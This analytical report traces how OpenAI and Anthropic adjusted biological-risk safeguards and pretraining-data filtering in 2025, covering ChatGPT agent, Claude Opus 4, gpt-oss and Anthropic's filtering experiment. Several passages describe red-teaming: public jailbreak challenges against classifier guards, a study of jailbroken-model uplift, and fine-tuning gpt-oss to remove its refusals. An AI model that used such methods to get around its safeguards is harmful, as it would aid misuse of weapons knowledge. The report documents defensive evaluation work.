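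OpenAI also tested the agent with people who had scientific training outside biology. Participants took one quiz about a biological threat with the agent's help and another without it. Average scores were 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without it on one topic, and 36.9% with it and 37.8% without it on the other. OpenAI concluded that the agent did not have a large effect. But participants used a version with safeguards, so the result is better evidence about the protected product than about the underlying model's capabilities.

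OpenAI activated safeguards in response to the High designation. It trained the model to refuse all requests for help with weapons and to withhold practical detail on biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses. A fast classifier checks all the agent's traffic for biology and passes anything relevant to a reasoning model, which determines whether the user may see the answer. OpenAI also bans users who seek help with weapons, pays outside researchers to find ways around its defences, and protects the model's weights against theft.

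OpenAI writes that these protections "start with how the underlying model is trained", but it then describes refusal training and does not mention filtering pretraining data. The published account summarises a longer internal report, so the company may have counted filtering as a safeguard without saying so. In any case, OpenAI had probably filtered the agent's pretraining data, since the agent belongs to the same family as o3. If so, the High designation did not trigger the filtering, which was already in place.

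OpenAI was also preparing a trusted access programme that depended on the model having extensive knowledge of sensitive biology. Vetted customers in biodefence and the life sciences would receive detailed answers that the public could not get. A wide filter would make the model less useful to those customers, but a narrow one, like the filter OpenAI described for GPT-4.5, would suit the programme because it would leave legitimate research in the corpus.

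OpenAI took the same approach with GPT-5. According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on 7 August, OpenAI treated the thinking version as High and adopted many safeguards similar to the agent's. SecureBio found this version about as capable as o3, which OpenAI had rated below High. On SecureBio's main virology test, GPT-5 scored 41.4% and o3 scored 42.0%. The higher rating therefore seems to reflect more caution at OpenAI rather than a sudden increase in the model's knowledge of biology.

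OpenAI described GPT-5's data filtering in nearly the same general terms it had used for o3. If the "on the cusp" warning had led to a stricter filter, GPT-5's release would have been a natural time to announce it. The warning was more than five months old by then, but OpenAI has not said when it finalised GPT-5's training data, so the warning may have come too late to affect that data.

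## February to May 2025: what Anthropic's ASL-3 decision changed

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025, two months before OpenAI first treated a product as High. The company published the test results behind the decision and two reports on the safeguards that followed, but reported no change to its filtering of weapons text.

### The warning from Claude 3.7 Sonnet

In October 2024, before it had a model that might need ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic published a non-binding plan for them with four layers of protection against misuse. It would vary users' access according to how much it trusted them, check conversations with classifiers as they happened, analyse them more thoroughly afterwards, and quickly patch any jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around a model's safeguards) it found. The four layers did not include data filtering.

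Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, made the plan more urgent. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* describes trials in which people had 12 hours over two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Outside participants scored 24% on average with only the internet and 50% with a version of the model without safeguards. Anthropic employees scored 27% and 57%. Both groups scored about 2.1 times as high with the model, though every plan still contained critical mistakes. Anthropic had estimated that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable, while five times or more would add significant risk.

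On a long virology task, the model scored 69.7%. A score below 50% would have counted as evidence that the model did not need ASL-3, and a score above 80% as evidence that it did. Anthropic concluded that its baseline ASL-2 safeguards were still appropriate but saw "a substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3. It also sped up its work on classifiers and monitoring.

After the launch, Anthropic decided to give its next top model stronger protections even if it had not yet established that they were necessary. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives two reasons: the company wanted to be ready before the protections became mandatory, and it expected to need time to improve them. Anthropic was clearly acting on a forecast from rising scores, before any model had definitely crossed a threshold. It had already planned to use classifiers, but the scores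 affected when it deployed them.

### The tests of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 together with a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the two models gives the scores from a new round of the planning trial, with eight to ten people in each group. Deloitte, a consultancy, marked the plans. The control group, which had only the internet, averaged 25%. People with Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and people with Opus 4 averaged 63%. Again, every participant made critical mistakes.

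Few developers had published comparable evidence. The non-profit Future of Life Institute lists a human uplift trial only for Anthropic in its table of seven AI companies. OpenAI had published one in 2024, but that trial tested the much older GPT-4.

| Test | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic's limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift in the planning trial | 1.70 times | 2.53 times | Acceptable up to 2.8 times, significant extra risk from 5 times |
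| First long virology task, five attempts | 0.55 | 0.83 | Below 0.5 suggests ASL-3 is unnecessary, above 0.8 suggests it is needed |
| Second long virology task, five attempts | 0.635 | 0.720 | As above |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 27 of 33 |

Opus 4's uplift was below the limit of 2.8 times, so the trial did not trigger ASL-3 automatically, but Anthropic judged the result too close to the limit to rule out the need for ASL-3. That was reasonable, because with so few participants the true uplift could easily have been higher. The trial could not have reached the upper limit, because the control group scored 25% and even perfect plans would have given an uplift of only four times. The marking scheme also made a large difference. When Deloitte applied its updated scheme to the Claude 3.7 Sonnet trial, the uplift fell from about 2.1 times to 1.53.

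The virology results were more worrying. On the first task, Opus 4 exceeded the level that Anthropic had set as evidence for ASL-3, though Anthropic said only that the results increased its concern. It attributed the improvement mainly to the design part of the tasks rather than the laboratory protocols. (The score of 69.7% from February is not comparable with these, because Anthropic now placed Claude 3.7 Sonnet below both new models.)

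Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience also red-teamed the two models over three days. They reported that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain parts of the process of acquiring a weapon. Sonnet 4 had improved too, but not enough to increase the risk of harm much. Both models still made errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding. Several of Anthropic's outside testers said Opus 4 "performed qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before.

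But the weapons questions showed no increase in dangerous knowledge. Both new models did slightly worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had beaten the experts on 18 questions. Anthropic considered this test unreliable because people marked the answers, and Anthropic did find better knowledge of biology in some areas. Still, much of the evidence for ASL-3 came from long, multi-step tasks in which the model used tools. As with ChatGPT agent, a pretraining filter would not be an obvious response to improvement on such tasks.

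Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) requires the company to treat a model as having passed the threshold if it cannot show that the model is far enough below it. Anthropic could show this for Sonnet 4, which it released under ASL-2, but not for Opus 4. It therefore treated Opus 4 as having passed the threshold without concluding that the model had actually crossed it.

Anthropic released Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 together but treated them differently, which is good evidence that test results influenced the safeguards. The comparison is imperfect, partly because Anthropic tested an earlier and probably weaker version of Sonnet 4 in the planning trial. Anthropic had also decided after Claude 3.7 Sonnet to put stronger safeguards on its next top model, so Opus 4 might have launched with them even if its results had been somewhat less concerning. In that case, the February results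 were the main trigger, and the May results gave Anthropic a reason to keep to its decision.

### What ASL-3 added

The ASL-3 decision brought six main measures to prevent misuse of Opus 4:

- classifier guards that work in real time and block only a narrow range of harmful information
- offline monitoring, in which more powerful classifiers look for jailbreaks after a conversation
- a bug bounty of $1,500 to $26,000 for people who report a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on most dangerous questions in a field
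- threat intelligence from outside firms, which search public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and leaked credentials
- rapid response, such as retraining the guards on variations of a newly discovered jailbreak
- access controls, under which vetted organisations with a legitimate need can use the model without some of the blocks

Anthropic also strengthened its security against theft of the model's weights, for example by limiting how much data can leave the systems that hold them.

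The guards are the central measure. To build them, Anthropic wrote descriptions of prohibited uses, clearly acceptable uses, and acceptable uses close to dangerous subjects. It generated example conversations of each kind and trained language models on them to identify what to block. At launch the guards covered only biological weapons, although the threshold covers all four CBRN categories. That narrower scope fits the findings, because Anthropic's own tests were about biology. It relied on government institutes in Britain and the United States for chemical risks, and on the US National Nuclear Security Administration for nuclear and radiological ones. OpenAI's data filter covered all four categories.

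Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) presents the evidence that the guards work. In a public challenge, Anthropic invited people to get past an earlier version and obtain answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got an answer to the first question, four got answers to all eight, each after an estimated 33 hours or more. The guards that Anthropic deployed were smaller than the tested version and designed to block fewer harmless requests, so they may have been easier to get past.

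Anthropic also tested whether a successful jailbreak would help a novice. It divided 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds, but no experience in biology, into three equal groups. One had only internet search tools, one had a model without safeguards, and one had a model with safeguards and a tool that applied a known jailbreak. The jailbreak group did no better than the search-only group at planning how to acquire a virus, even though it had an extra day because of technical problems. The group using the model without safeguards did significantly better than both. The result is preliminary and covers only one jailbreak, but it suggests that safeguards can make a model much less useful to a malicious person without removing its knowledge.

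### No mention of filtering weapons text

Anthropic does not name pretraining data filtering as an ASL-3 measure in either of its two reports on the decision. The only data filtering it describes in them is part of the older ASL-2 standard, which it reproduces in an appendix to each report. Under that standard, Anthropic checks for harmful material in the data that customers use to train its models further. This check does not cover the pretraining corpus.

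Anthropic also did not list pretraining filters among its possible future responses. If people found too many jailbreaks, Anthropic wrote, it might run classifiers on the model's internal activity, block text that matched set patterns, use larger and more expensive guards, pay higher bounties, or improve its infrastructure. For the most serious attacks it allowed for "entirely new defense techniques", which could include pretraining filters.

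One provision of Anthropic's responsible scaling policy covers pretraining. If a model needs ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic cannot yet provide, the company will measure the capabilities of any new model while pretraining it. If the new model becomes as capable as the existing one, Anthropic will pause training until its security is strong enough. The policy does not require any change to the pretraining data.

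The Claude 4 system card's only statement about filtering is that Anthropic used "several data cleaning and filtering methods", including removing duplicates and classification, for both Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. The classification could have targeted weapons text, or it could have targeted spam or poor writing. Anthropic had used almost the same words for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and later used them again for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The statement therefore doesn't show whether the ASL-3 decision changed the filtering.

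The Claude 4 card also describes a test that did affect Anthropic's plans for pretraining data. An early version of Opus 4 sometimes repeated invented details from one of the company's experiments on AI deception. Anthropic concluded that the model had learned them from about 150,000 public transcripts of the experiment in its pretraining data. The company largely corrected the problem with further training, and began adding machine-readable markers to the transcripts it publishes so that developers can more easily exclude them from future pretraining data.

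Anthropic documented the link between this problem, which had nothing to do with weapons, and its pretraining data. It described the test result, the data responsible and the change it was making for later models. It published no similar account for its biological results.

### How much the omission proves

Both reports are incomplete. Before publishing the safeguards report, Anthropic removed proprietary information and details that could help attackers, and a company might regard its filtering methods as proprietary. But Anthropic could have mentioned a filter without explaining how it worked, as OpenAI had done several times. The report also has a table matching Anthropic's safeguards to each requirement of the ASL-3 standard. For the requirement to have several layers of defence, the table lists refusal training, classifier guards and ways of detecting jailbreaks, but not a weapons filter,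 which would have been an obvious addition.

The policy allows for pretraining filtering to be added later. In its description of layered defences, Anthropic calls the field an active area of research and says that new technologies "may be added when ready". It could therefore have treated filtering as a future ASL-3 safeguard, but the wording does not show that it had planned to. Anthropic did not publish its own filtering experiment until August, three months later.

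Timing is a better explanation. Opus 4's own results came too late to change its corpus. The results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet came in February, and Anthropic drew on public web data up to March for the new models, so it may have had some time to change the corpus. But most of the corpus was probably settled by February, because the models were ready for release in May.

Timing does not explain everything, however. Anthropic published its plan for ASL-3 in October 2024, about five months before the cutoff for its web data. The plan could have included a filter, at least for a later model, but it described only protections for deployed models and their weights. This suggests Anthropic did not see data filtering as a main part of ASL-3, even when it had time to prepare.

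Filtering may also be missing from the list because of how Anthropic defined the standard. ASL-3 requires the company to stop people from misusing a dangerous capability that a model has, or may have. A good filter would make the model less capable, so its effect would appear in the test results rather than among the safeguards. Anthropic could have routinely filtered weapons text from Opus 4's corpus and had no reason to mention it in an ASL-3 report. The omission is fairly good evidence that the ASL-3 decision did not lead to a new filter, but weak evidence that Anthropic had no filter at all.

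The new measures left some risks that a filter might have reduced. Anthropic expected effective universal jailbreaks to be publicly available up to 10–20% of the time, though they would probably reduce the model's abilities somewhat. It also recognised that someone who stole the weights could run Opus 4 without its safeguards. In both cases, a model with less knowledge of weapons would be less useful to an attacker. Anthropic instead relied on patching jailbreaks quickly and making theft difficult.

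Anthropic described the same priorities in later accounts. In September 2025, after publishing the filtering experiment, it discussed how to address biological risk and named classifier guards and monitoring as its deployment safeguards, but did not mention data filtering. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that the need to comply with ASL-3 had led it to develop better methods of blocking dangerous content, "specifically, input and output classifiers".

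## August 2025: OpenAI reuses the GPT-4o filter for gpt-oss

The classifier guards that Anthropic and OpenAI deployed in the spring and summer of 2025 protect only models that the companies run themselves. On 5 August, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, which anyone could download. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI had screened their pretraining data with the CBRN filter it built for GPT-4o and reduced the amount of biology in the data. Before the release, it trained a copy of the larger model to be as dangerous as possible, to find out what an attacker could achieve.

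### Two changes to the pretraining data

OpenAI wrote in the gpt-oss model card that it had filtered the data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing the CBRN filters from GPT-4o. The emphasis on biosecurity was new, as OpenAI had listed CBRN next to hateful and violent content for GPT-4o without singling out biology. But OpenAI reported no change to the filter and again gave no figures for how much text the filter removed.

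OpenAI disclosed the second measure only in a research paper by its staff. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, report that the company downsampled several biology datasets by a factor of about two. They do not name the datasets or give a reason. The company may have dropped half the documents, or shown the model each document half as often. Either method would reduce the model's exposure to papers on crop breeding as much as to papers on deadly viruses.

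| | CBRN filter | Downsampling |
|---|---|---|
| What it targets | Documents judged harmful | Several biology datasets, harmful or not |
| Use in other OpenAI models | GPT-4o, the o-series and GPT-4.5 | None reported, and o4-mini did not have it |
| Test of its effect | None published | A rough comparison with o4-mini |

OpenAI already had the filter and had been using it, or something close to it, on closed models, so it needed no new reason to use it on gpt-oss. The downsampling seems to have been a new decision, so it needs a separate explanation.

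### The order of events

The models' knowledge cutoff is June 2024, so OpenAI cannot have finished assembling the corpus before then. It has not said when pretraining began, and the run was small enough to have happened at almost any time in the following year. OpenAI says training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which would take about nine days with 10,000 chips or about six weeks with 2,000.

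In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open model, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models. On 31 March he announced that the company would release one, as Goldman (2025) reported in *Why OpenAI caved to open-source*. Willison (2025) quotes Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, who promised the model "in the coming months" and cited demand from startups and developers who wanted to customise models or run them on their own machines.

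OpenAI then delayed the release twice. It had planned to release the model by the end of June, but Altman said the research team had made unexpected progress and needed more time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI postpones open-weight AI until summer*. On 11 July, the week before the planned launch, Altman postponed it again to run more safety tests and review "high-risk areas". He explained that once the weights are out, "they can't be pulled back", Gizmodo reports. Aidan Clark, who worked on the model, likewise said that "this one can't be deprecated", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

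The second delay shows that OpenAI was willing to change its plans to allow more safety testing. But with the launch only a week away, pretraining must already have been over, so the extra tests could affect whether and when OpenAI released the model but not what it had learned in pretraining.

| Finding | Date | Could it have influenced gpt-oss's pretraining data? |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' tests of GPT-4 | August 2022 to March 2023 | Yes, though OpenAI has never linked them to the filter |
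| First Medium ratings for the o-series | September to December 2024 | Possibly |
| Warning that models were "on the cusp" of High | February 2025 | Possibly, if OpenAI pretrained gpt-oss in the spring |
| Warning that upcoming models would reach High | June 2025 | Almost certainly not |
| ChatGPT agent treated as High | July 2025 | No |
| Malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss | Summer 2025 | No |

The downsampling could therefore have been a response to the Medium ratings, and perhaps to the February warning, but the most alarming findings came too late to have prompted it.

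### How malicious fine-tuning worked

Developers of open models had usually tested whether the released version refused dangerous requests. Those tests reveal little about how dangerous an open-weight model could become, because an attacker can train the refusals away and then teach the model more about a dangerous subject. Wallace and colleagues therefore imitated an attacker who had machine learning expertise, suitable data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but lacked the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

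OpenAI researchers started with a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b and removed its refusals through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and its parameters are adjusted towards those that earn a reward. They rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero, while the model kept its ability to answer difficult science questions.

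The team also trained the biological version to browse the web while reasoning, because OpenAI had already found that browsing greatly improved scores on biological risk tests. The training data included the browsing data from deep research, the biology and chemistry questions from WMDP, and a dataset on practical know-how that OpenAI had created with Gryphon Scientific. In early trials, the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so the team had o3 introduce errors into existing procedures and trained gpt-oss to find them.

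They then compared the result with a version of o3 without refusals and with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI had rated o3 below High, so a weaker model would presumably be below High too. The Chinese models showed what an attacker could already download.

OpenAI had first tried the method on o4-mini and shared the early results with three outside reviewers. One was METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR (2025) published its own account in October, under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review and approve the text. In its guidelines, OpenAI asked only for recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days and that would draw out more dangerous capabilities or add useful tests. In an earlier version, it had also invited suggestions for mitigations. METR made 17 recommendations;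 one was a low-priority mitigation, which OpenAI did not adopt.

These terms suited a review of a nearly finished model, but they left the reviewers very little chance to influence the pretraining data, even if they found the results alarming.

### What the fine-tuned model could do

Wallace and colleagues used four biology tests of their own. One requires long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and another covers tacit knowledge, the practical knowledge that specialists seldom write down. ProtocolQA tests whether a model can identify what went wrong in published laboratory procedures. TroubleshootingBench, which was new, does the same with procedures that scientists had used themselves and that are not available online.

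| Test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b against experts | Against o3 | Against the rival open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers on biological threats | About 20% | Better | Worse | About level with all three |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% (experts' most common answers) | Worse | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | 42% (median expert) | Worse | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
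| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Worse | Worse | Significantly better than all three |

In separate tests by SecureBio, the fine-tuned versions scored about the same as o3 on average, and roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. OpenAI says SecureBio rated gpt-oss below o3 for reliability and depth in a wider assessment that included red-teaming. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence and concluded that even the fine-tuned model had not reached High for biological and chemical risk or for cybersecurity.

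Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. The released model scored zero on the long-answer test because it refused every question, and the fine-tuned version beat the experts. A pretraining filter doesn't stop a model from looking things up, so these results are weak evidence of how much dangerous knowledge the filter kept out of gpt-oss's parameters.

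The conclusion that the model was below High depended heavily on tests of laboratory troubleshooting. METR points out that o3 had beaten the expert baselines on three of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. METR asked for extra checks on ProtocolQA, and OpenAI found that an earlier version had overstated the models' scores. OpenAI corrected the test and ran it again on all the models. One reviewer recommended dropping ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it was an imperfect measure of real troubleshooting. OpenAI kept it, arguing that it gave a safety signal no other test provided. The new TroubleshootingBench supports the same conclusion, since o3 and gpt-oss both scored below the experts.

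Outsiders cannot check how OpenAI weighed these scores. The company told METR that it had set internal thresholds for High in advance, but it did not share the thresholds or the reasons for them. METR classed five of its six most urgent recommendations as implemented and the sixth, a request for clear criteria for High, as only partially addressed.

### Arguments over the release

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) says that the fine-tuning results "informed our decision to release" the models. It argues that open models help researchers and give smaller organisations access to AI they could not otherwise afford. OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) adds that governments and companies can run such models where the law requires data to stay in the country. It also argues that widespread use of American models would spread American standards. Altman expected "far more good than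 bad" to come from the release, and said that people should be able to control and modify their own AI.

OpenAI argued that releasing gpt-oss would add little biological risk, mainly by comparing it with open models that were already available. On most of its tests, at least one of those models scored close to gpt-oss. OpenAI probably underestimated what the other models could do, because it had not fine-tuned them or given them the same tools as gpt-oss. This makes its claim more convincing.

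Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, was mostly satisfied with OpenAI's biological tests but did not think they ruled out serious danger. He put the chance that gpt-oss-120b would in hindsight count as High at about 25%, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*. That is a lot of doubt for a release that OpenAI cannot reverse, but Greenblatt still thought that releasing the model made the world safer on balance.

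Mowshowitz objected to the comparison with rivals because, if each company may release a model slightly better than the best one available, small steps can lead to a very dangerous model without any company breaking the rule. Wallace and colleagues share this concern and recommend that developers consider absolute risk as well as added risk. Mowshowitz also thought one of the biology results looked like a potentially substantial jump, but his main reason for calling the release a huge mistake was that Chinese companies could learn from the models and catch up.

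Several critics of open release praised the testing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, welcomed the fine-tuning and the outside review. He added that OpenAI had once committed to testing all its frontier models this rigorously, had not kept the commitment, and had then quietly removed it.

### The comparison with o4-mini

OpenAI's only published evidence on the effect of either data measure is a comparison of gpt-oss with o4-mini, the closed reasoning model it released in April 2025. The two models do about equally well on general tests of science and mathematics, but OpenAI had not downsampled o4-mini's biology data in the same way. Wallace and colleagues therefore expected o4-mini to do better on biology. They trained o4-mini not to refuse, using the same data as for gpt-oss, and compared the two models' scores.

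After the biology data was halved, gpt-oss still did about as well on biology as its general ability would suggest. The team described its performance as "not off trend", concluded that the downsampling had no substantial effect, and wrote that "pre-training filtering did not lead to easy wins".

The word "filtering" is misleading here, because the comparison tests the halving of the biology data, not the CBRN filter. OpenAI reported filtering CBRN data for o4-mini as well. If both models had much the same filter, comparing them cannot show how much dangerous knowledge the filter removed.

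To test the filter, OpenAI could have pretrained a second copy of gpt-oss on unfiltered data. With less compute, it could have continued training the finished model on the documents the filter had removed, to see whether the model became more dangerous. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this further training might have increased the model's capabilities beyond what reinforcement learning achieved, because many harmful abilities depend more on knowledge of the world than on reasoning. They left it for future work, so their worst case excludes an attacker who collects the missing documents and trains the model on them.

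The comparison is also a weak test of the halving. OpenAI has not published o4-mini's size or training corpus, and the two models may differ in many ways that affect their biology scores. On SimpleQA, a test of factual recall without web access, OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-120b answered 16.8% of questions correctly and o4-mini 23.4%, a gap it attributes to gpt-oss being smaller. Some other difference in training could have raised gpt-oss's biology scores and hidden a modest loss from the halving.

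Halving a dataset is a poor way to remove a particular fact. Suppose the fact appears in ten papers and the developer drops each one with a probability of one half. The chance that all ten disappear is one in 1,024. The model may learn the fact less reliably from the remaining papers, but it will often still learn it, and the fact may also appear in textbooks or on ordinary web pages. A good filter would try to remove all ten papers, so the disappointing result for downsampling is little evidence against targeted filtering.

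Wallace and colleagues also concluded that, because the model lost so little when OpenAI halved the biology data, an attacker might gain little by training it on more biology. This is reasonable for ordinary biology papers, but it does not follow for the documents that the CBRN filter removed, because OpenAI had picked those out for being harmful.

### Open release or worrying results?

OpenAI had a good reason to treat the data for gpt-oss differently. It wrote in the model card that it could not add further mitigations or revoke access after releasing the weights. Anything it wanted to keep from attackers therefore had to be missing from the model before release.

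OpenAI was already using the filter for closed models, so open release does not explain it very well. At most, open release gave OpenAI a stronger reason to keep the filter and mention it prominently.

Worsening test results do not explain the reuse well either. OpenAI's biological ratings had risen since GPT-4o, so the natural response would have been a stricter filter, especially for a model it could never withdraw. OpenAI reported using the old one. It may have lowered the score at which the filter rejects a document and still called this reuse, but it has published nothing to suggest that it did.

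Open release is a better explanation for the downsampling. OpenAI did not apply the measure to o4-mini, which had similar abilities but was available only through the company's own interface. OpenAI also seems to have already planned to release gpt-oss openly when it pretrained the models. Wallace and colleagues write that they set out to study the worst case when "preparing to train and release" them. Goldman's *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (2025) reports that Dylan Patel, an industry analyst, thinks OpenAI deliberately built the models from publicly known components to avoid revealing its own techniques. A developer has to choose a model's architecture before pretraining it, so if Patel is right, OpenAI had decided on open release before pretraining began.

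Alternatively, OpenAI may have pretrained o4-mini first, become more worried about biology, and then downsampled the data for its next model, which happened to be gpt-oss. If so, it should have done the same for later closed models. It has not reported doing so for GPT-5, released two days after gpt-oss, but it described that model's data only in general terms.

Capability findings may still have influenced which subject OpenAI chose to filter. It reported downsampling biology data but no similar reduction in cybersecurity data, and its models were close to the High capability threshold in biology and well below it in cybersecurity. The choice may also have been practical, because OpenAI wanted gpt-oss to be good at coding, and it would be hard to remove much knowledge of hacking without hurting that ability. Most likely, the planned release led OpenAI to take an extra precaution and the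 test results led it to focus on biology, but OpenAI has confirmed neither.

Goldman cites industry insiders who pointed to three reasons for publishing the weights: competition from DeepSeek and Meta, customers' demand for models they could run themselves, and OpenAI's shrinking lead. Test results had little to do with the decision. If open release prompted the downsampling, commercial pressure indirectly caused it.

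If the malicious fine-tuning tests had produced worrying results, OpenAI could have changed the pretraining data. Mowshowitz estimates that the computing for gpt-oss-120b cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million, so OpenAI could have afforded to pretrain the model again on a more strictly filtered corpus. That would be much harder to justify for a flagship model. The results were reassuring enough that OpenAI did not need to retrain gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI relied on the same results when it later released gpt-oss-safeguard, versions of the gpt-oss models that classify content. It had trained these versions without additional biological data and judged that the earlier worst-case findings still applied.

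Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may eventually reach High. They write that developers will probably need new approaches to keep releasing them safely, such as ways to prevent users from training a model for certain tasks, and technologies that make society more resilient to biological and other threats. They do not propose stricter filtering of pretraining data.

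## August 2025: Anthropic tests filtering by training models from scratch

OpenAI had filtered CBRN text from several models without publishing a test of the filter. On 19 August 2025, two weeks after the release of gpt-oss, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published a test of their own filter. They trained some language models on filtered data and others on unfiltered data, then compared the two groups. Filtering modestly lowered scores on a test of weapons-related knowledge and did not clearly harm other abilities. The team did not attribute the work to a worrying test result, and Anthropic has not said that it used the filter on any model it released.

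### How the experiment worked

A classifier scored every document in the pretraining corpus for harmfulness. The team removed the documents that scored above a cut-off and trained a model from scratch on the rest. A lower cut-off removes more harmful text but also more harmless text, so they tried several cut-offs.

Removing documents also shrinks the corpus, and a model that learns from less text may do worse at everything. Chen and colleagues therefore drew the filtered corpus from a larger pool, so that it had as many examples as the unfiltered one. They trained the models in pairs, one on each corpus, so any difference within a pair should reflect which documents the models learned from rather than how many. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o4-mini did not control for corpus size in this way.

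The team does not report what share of the corpus the filter removed, so its strictness is hard to judge. The team also describes the size of the main models only as "medium" and does not describe the documents that replaced the removed ones. If many of the replacements were ordinary biology papers, they could have made up for harmless knowledge that the filter took out.

### Choosing a classifier

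The team tried six methods of recognising CBRN text, counting two versions of one of them.

| Method | How it works | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned constitutional classifier | A small language model learns from labelled examples of harmful and harmless text | Moderate |
| Prompted constitutional classifier | Claude 3.5 Sonnet receives written rules about CBRN content and flags text that breaks them | High |
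| Holdout loss (two versions) | A model specialised in harmful text and an ordinary model both try to predict the document | High |
| FastText | A simple program learns which words and pairs of words are typical of harmful text | Very low |
| Named entities | A program measures how often a document uses names from a list of sensitive terms | Lowest |

The "constitution" is a written description of what counts as harmful. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced the approach in February as a defence against jailbreaks, and it became the basis of the ASL-3 guards. Chen and colleagues applied it to documents instead of conversations.

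Holdout loss compares how well two models predict a document. One is an ordinary model, and the other has learned from harmful documents, so it predicts similar documents unusually well. If it predicts a new document much better than the ordinary model does, that document is probably harmful. The team made one such model by training it further on harmful text and another by putting harmful examples in its prompt.

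The researchers had no documents that they already knew to be harmful or harmless, so they generated some to compare the methods. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless documents by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. A version of the same model that did not refuse requests wrote the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP. The researchers used this artificial test set for every method except the list of names, which was meant to catch only certain kinds of harmful text.

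The researchers reported the results as F1 scores. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged documents that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful documents that are flagged). A classifier scores 1 only if it flags every harmful document and no harmless ones. The prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 0.96. The fine-tuned classifier came second, at 0.94, although it used a model much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is itself smaller than Sonnet.

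Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over an entire pretraining corpus would have cost too much, so the team used the fine-tuned classifier for the full scan. Judging by these scores, the team lost very little accuracy by doing so.

An F1 score of 0.94 on a small artificial test is a poor guide to how many errors a classifier will make in a real corpus, where harmful documents are rare. A classifier that catches 94% of harmful documents and wrongly flags 6% of harmless ones would score 0.94 on a test with equal numbers of each. In a corpus of a million documents, of which 100 are harmful, it would catch 94 of them and also flag about 60,000 harmless documents. A developer can avoid most of these false alarms by raising the cut-off for flagging a document, but will then miss more harmful text.

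Chen and colleagues looked at samples of the real documents that their classifier had flagged and found that the samples matched the kind of information they wanted to remove. This is some evidence that the classifier raised few false alarms, though they do not report how many samples they read. The check could not reveal harmful documents that the classifier missed, because it covered only flagged documents.

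### Why the more accurate classifier did not help

The researchers also tried combining the fine-tuned classifier with other methods. Adding the list of sensitive names did not consistently improve results, perhaps because the classifier already caught most documents containing those names.

Adding the prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a second step gave worse results. The combined filter had the best F1 score, but models trained on the data it filtered scored slightly higher on WMDP than models trained with no filtering. The rise may have been chance, but a filter built from the two most accurate classifiers should have produced a clear fall.

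Chen and colleagues suggest that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones in their test. Claude's answers to exam questions are short and on topic, whereas dangerous information on the web may be a few lines in a long article about something else. They also suggest that harmfulness is hard to define in written instructions and that a model may learn it better from labelled examples.

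The second step's design may have contributed. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked only documents the first classifier had flagged, as in a typical two-step filter, it may have returned many to the corpus that seemed harmless under its rules but from which the model still learned something relevant to WMDP.

Either way, the result shows why measuring a classifier's accuracy is a poor substitute for training a model on the filtered data and testing it. OpenAI has not published the accuracy of its CBRN filter, and even if it did, outsiders would not know how much the filter reduced its models' dangerous knowledge.

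### What the 33% reduction means

The team chose the fine-tuned classifier on its own, and reported its main result at a cut-off score of 0.939. At that setting, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. The researchers measured the fall against the part of the score above 25%, the level expected from guessing:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

The filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing, but it reduced the number of correct answers by roughly 9%. Out of 1,000 questions, the unfiltered model would answer about 337 correctly and the filtered one about 308.

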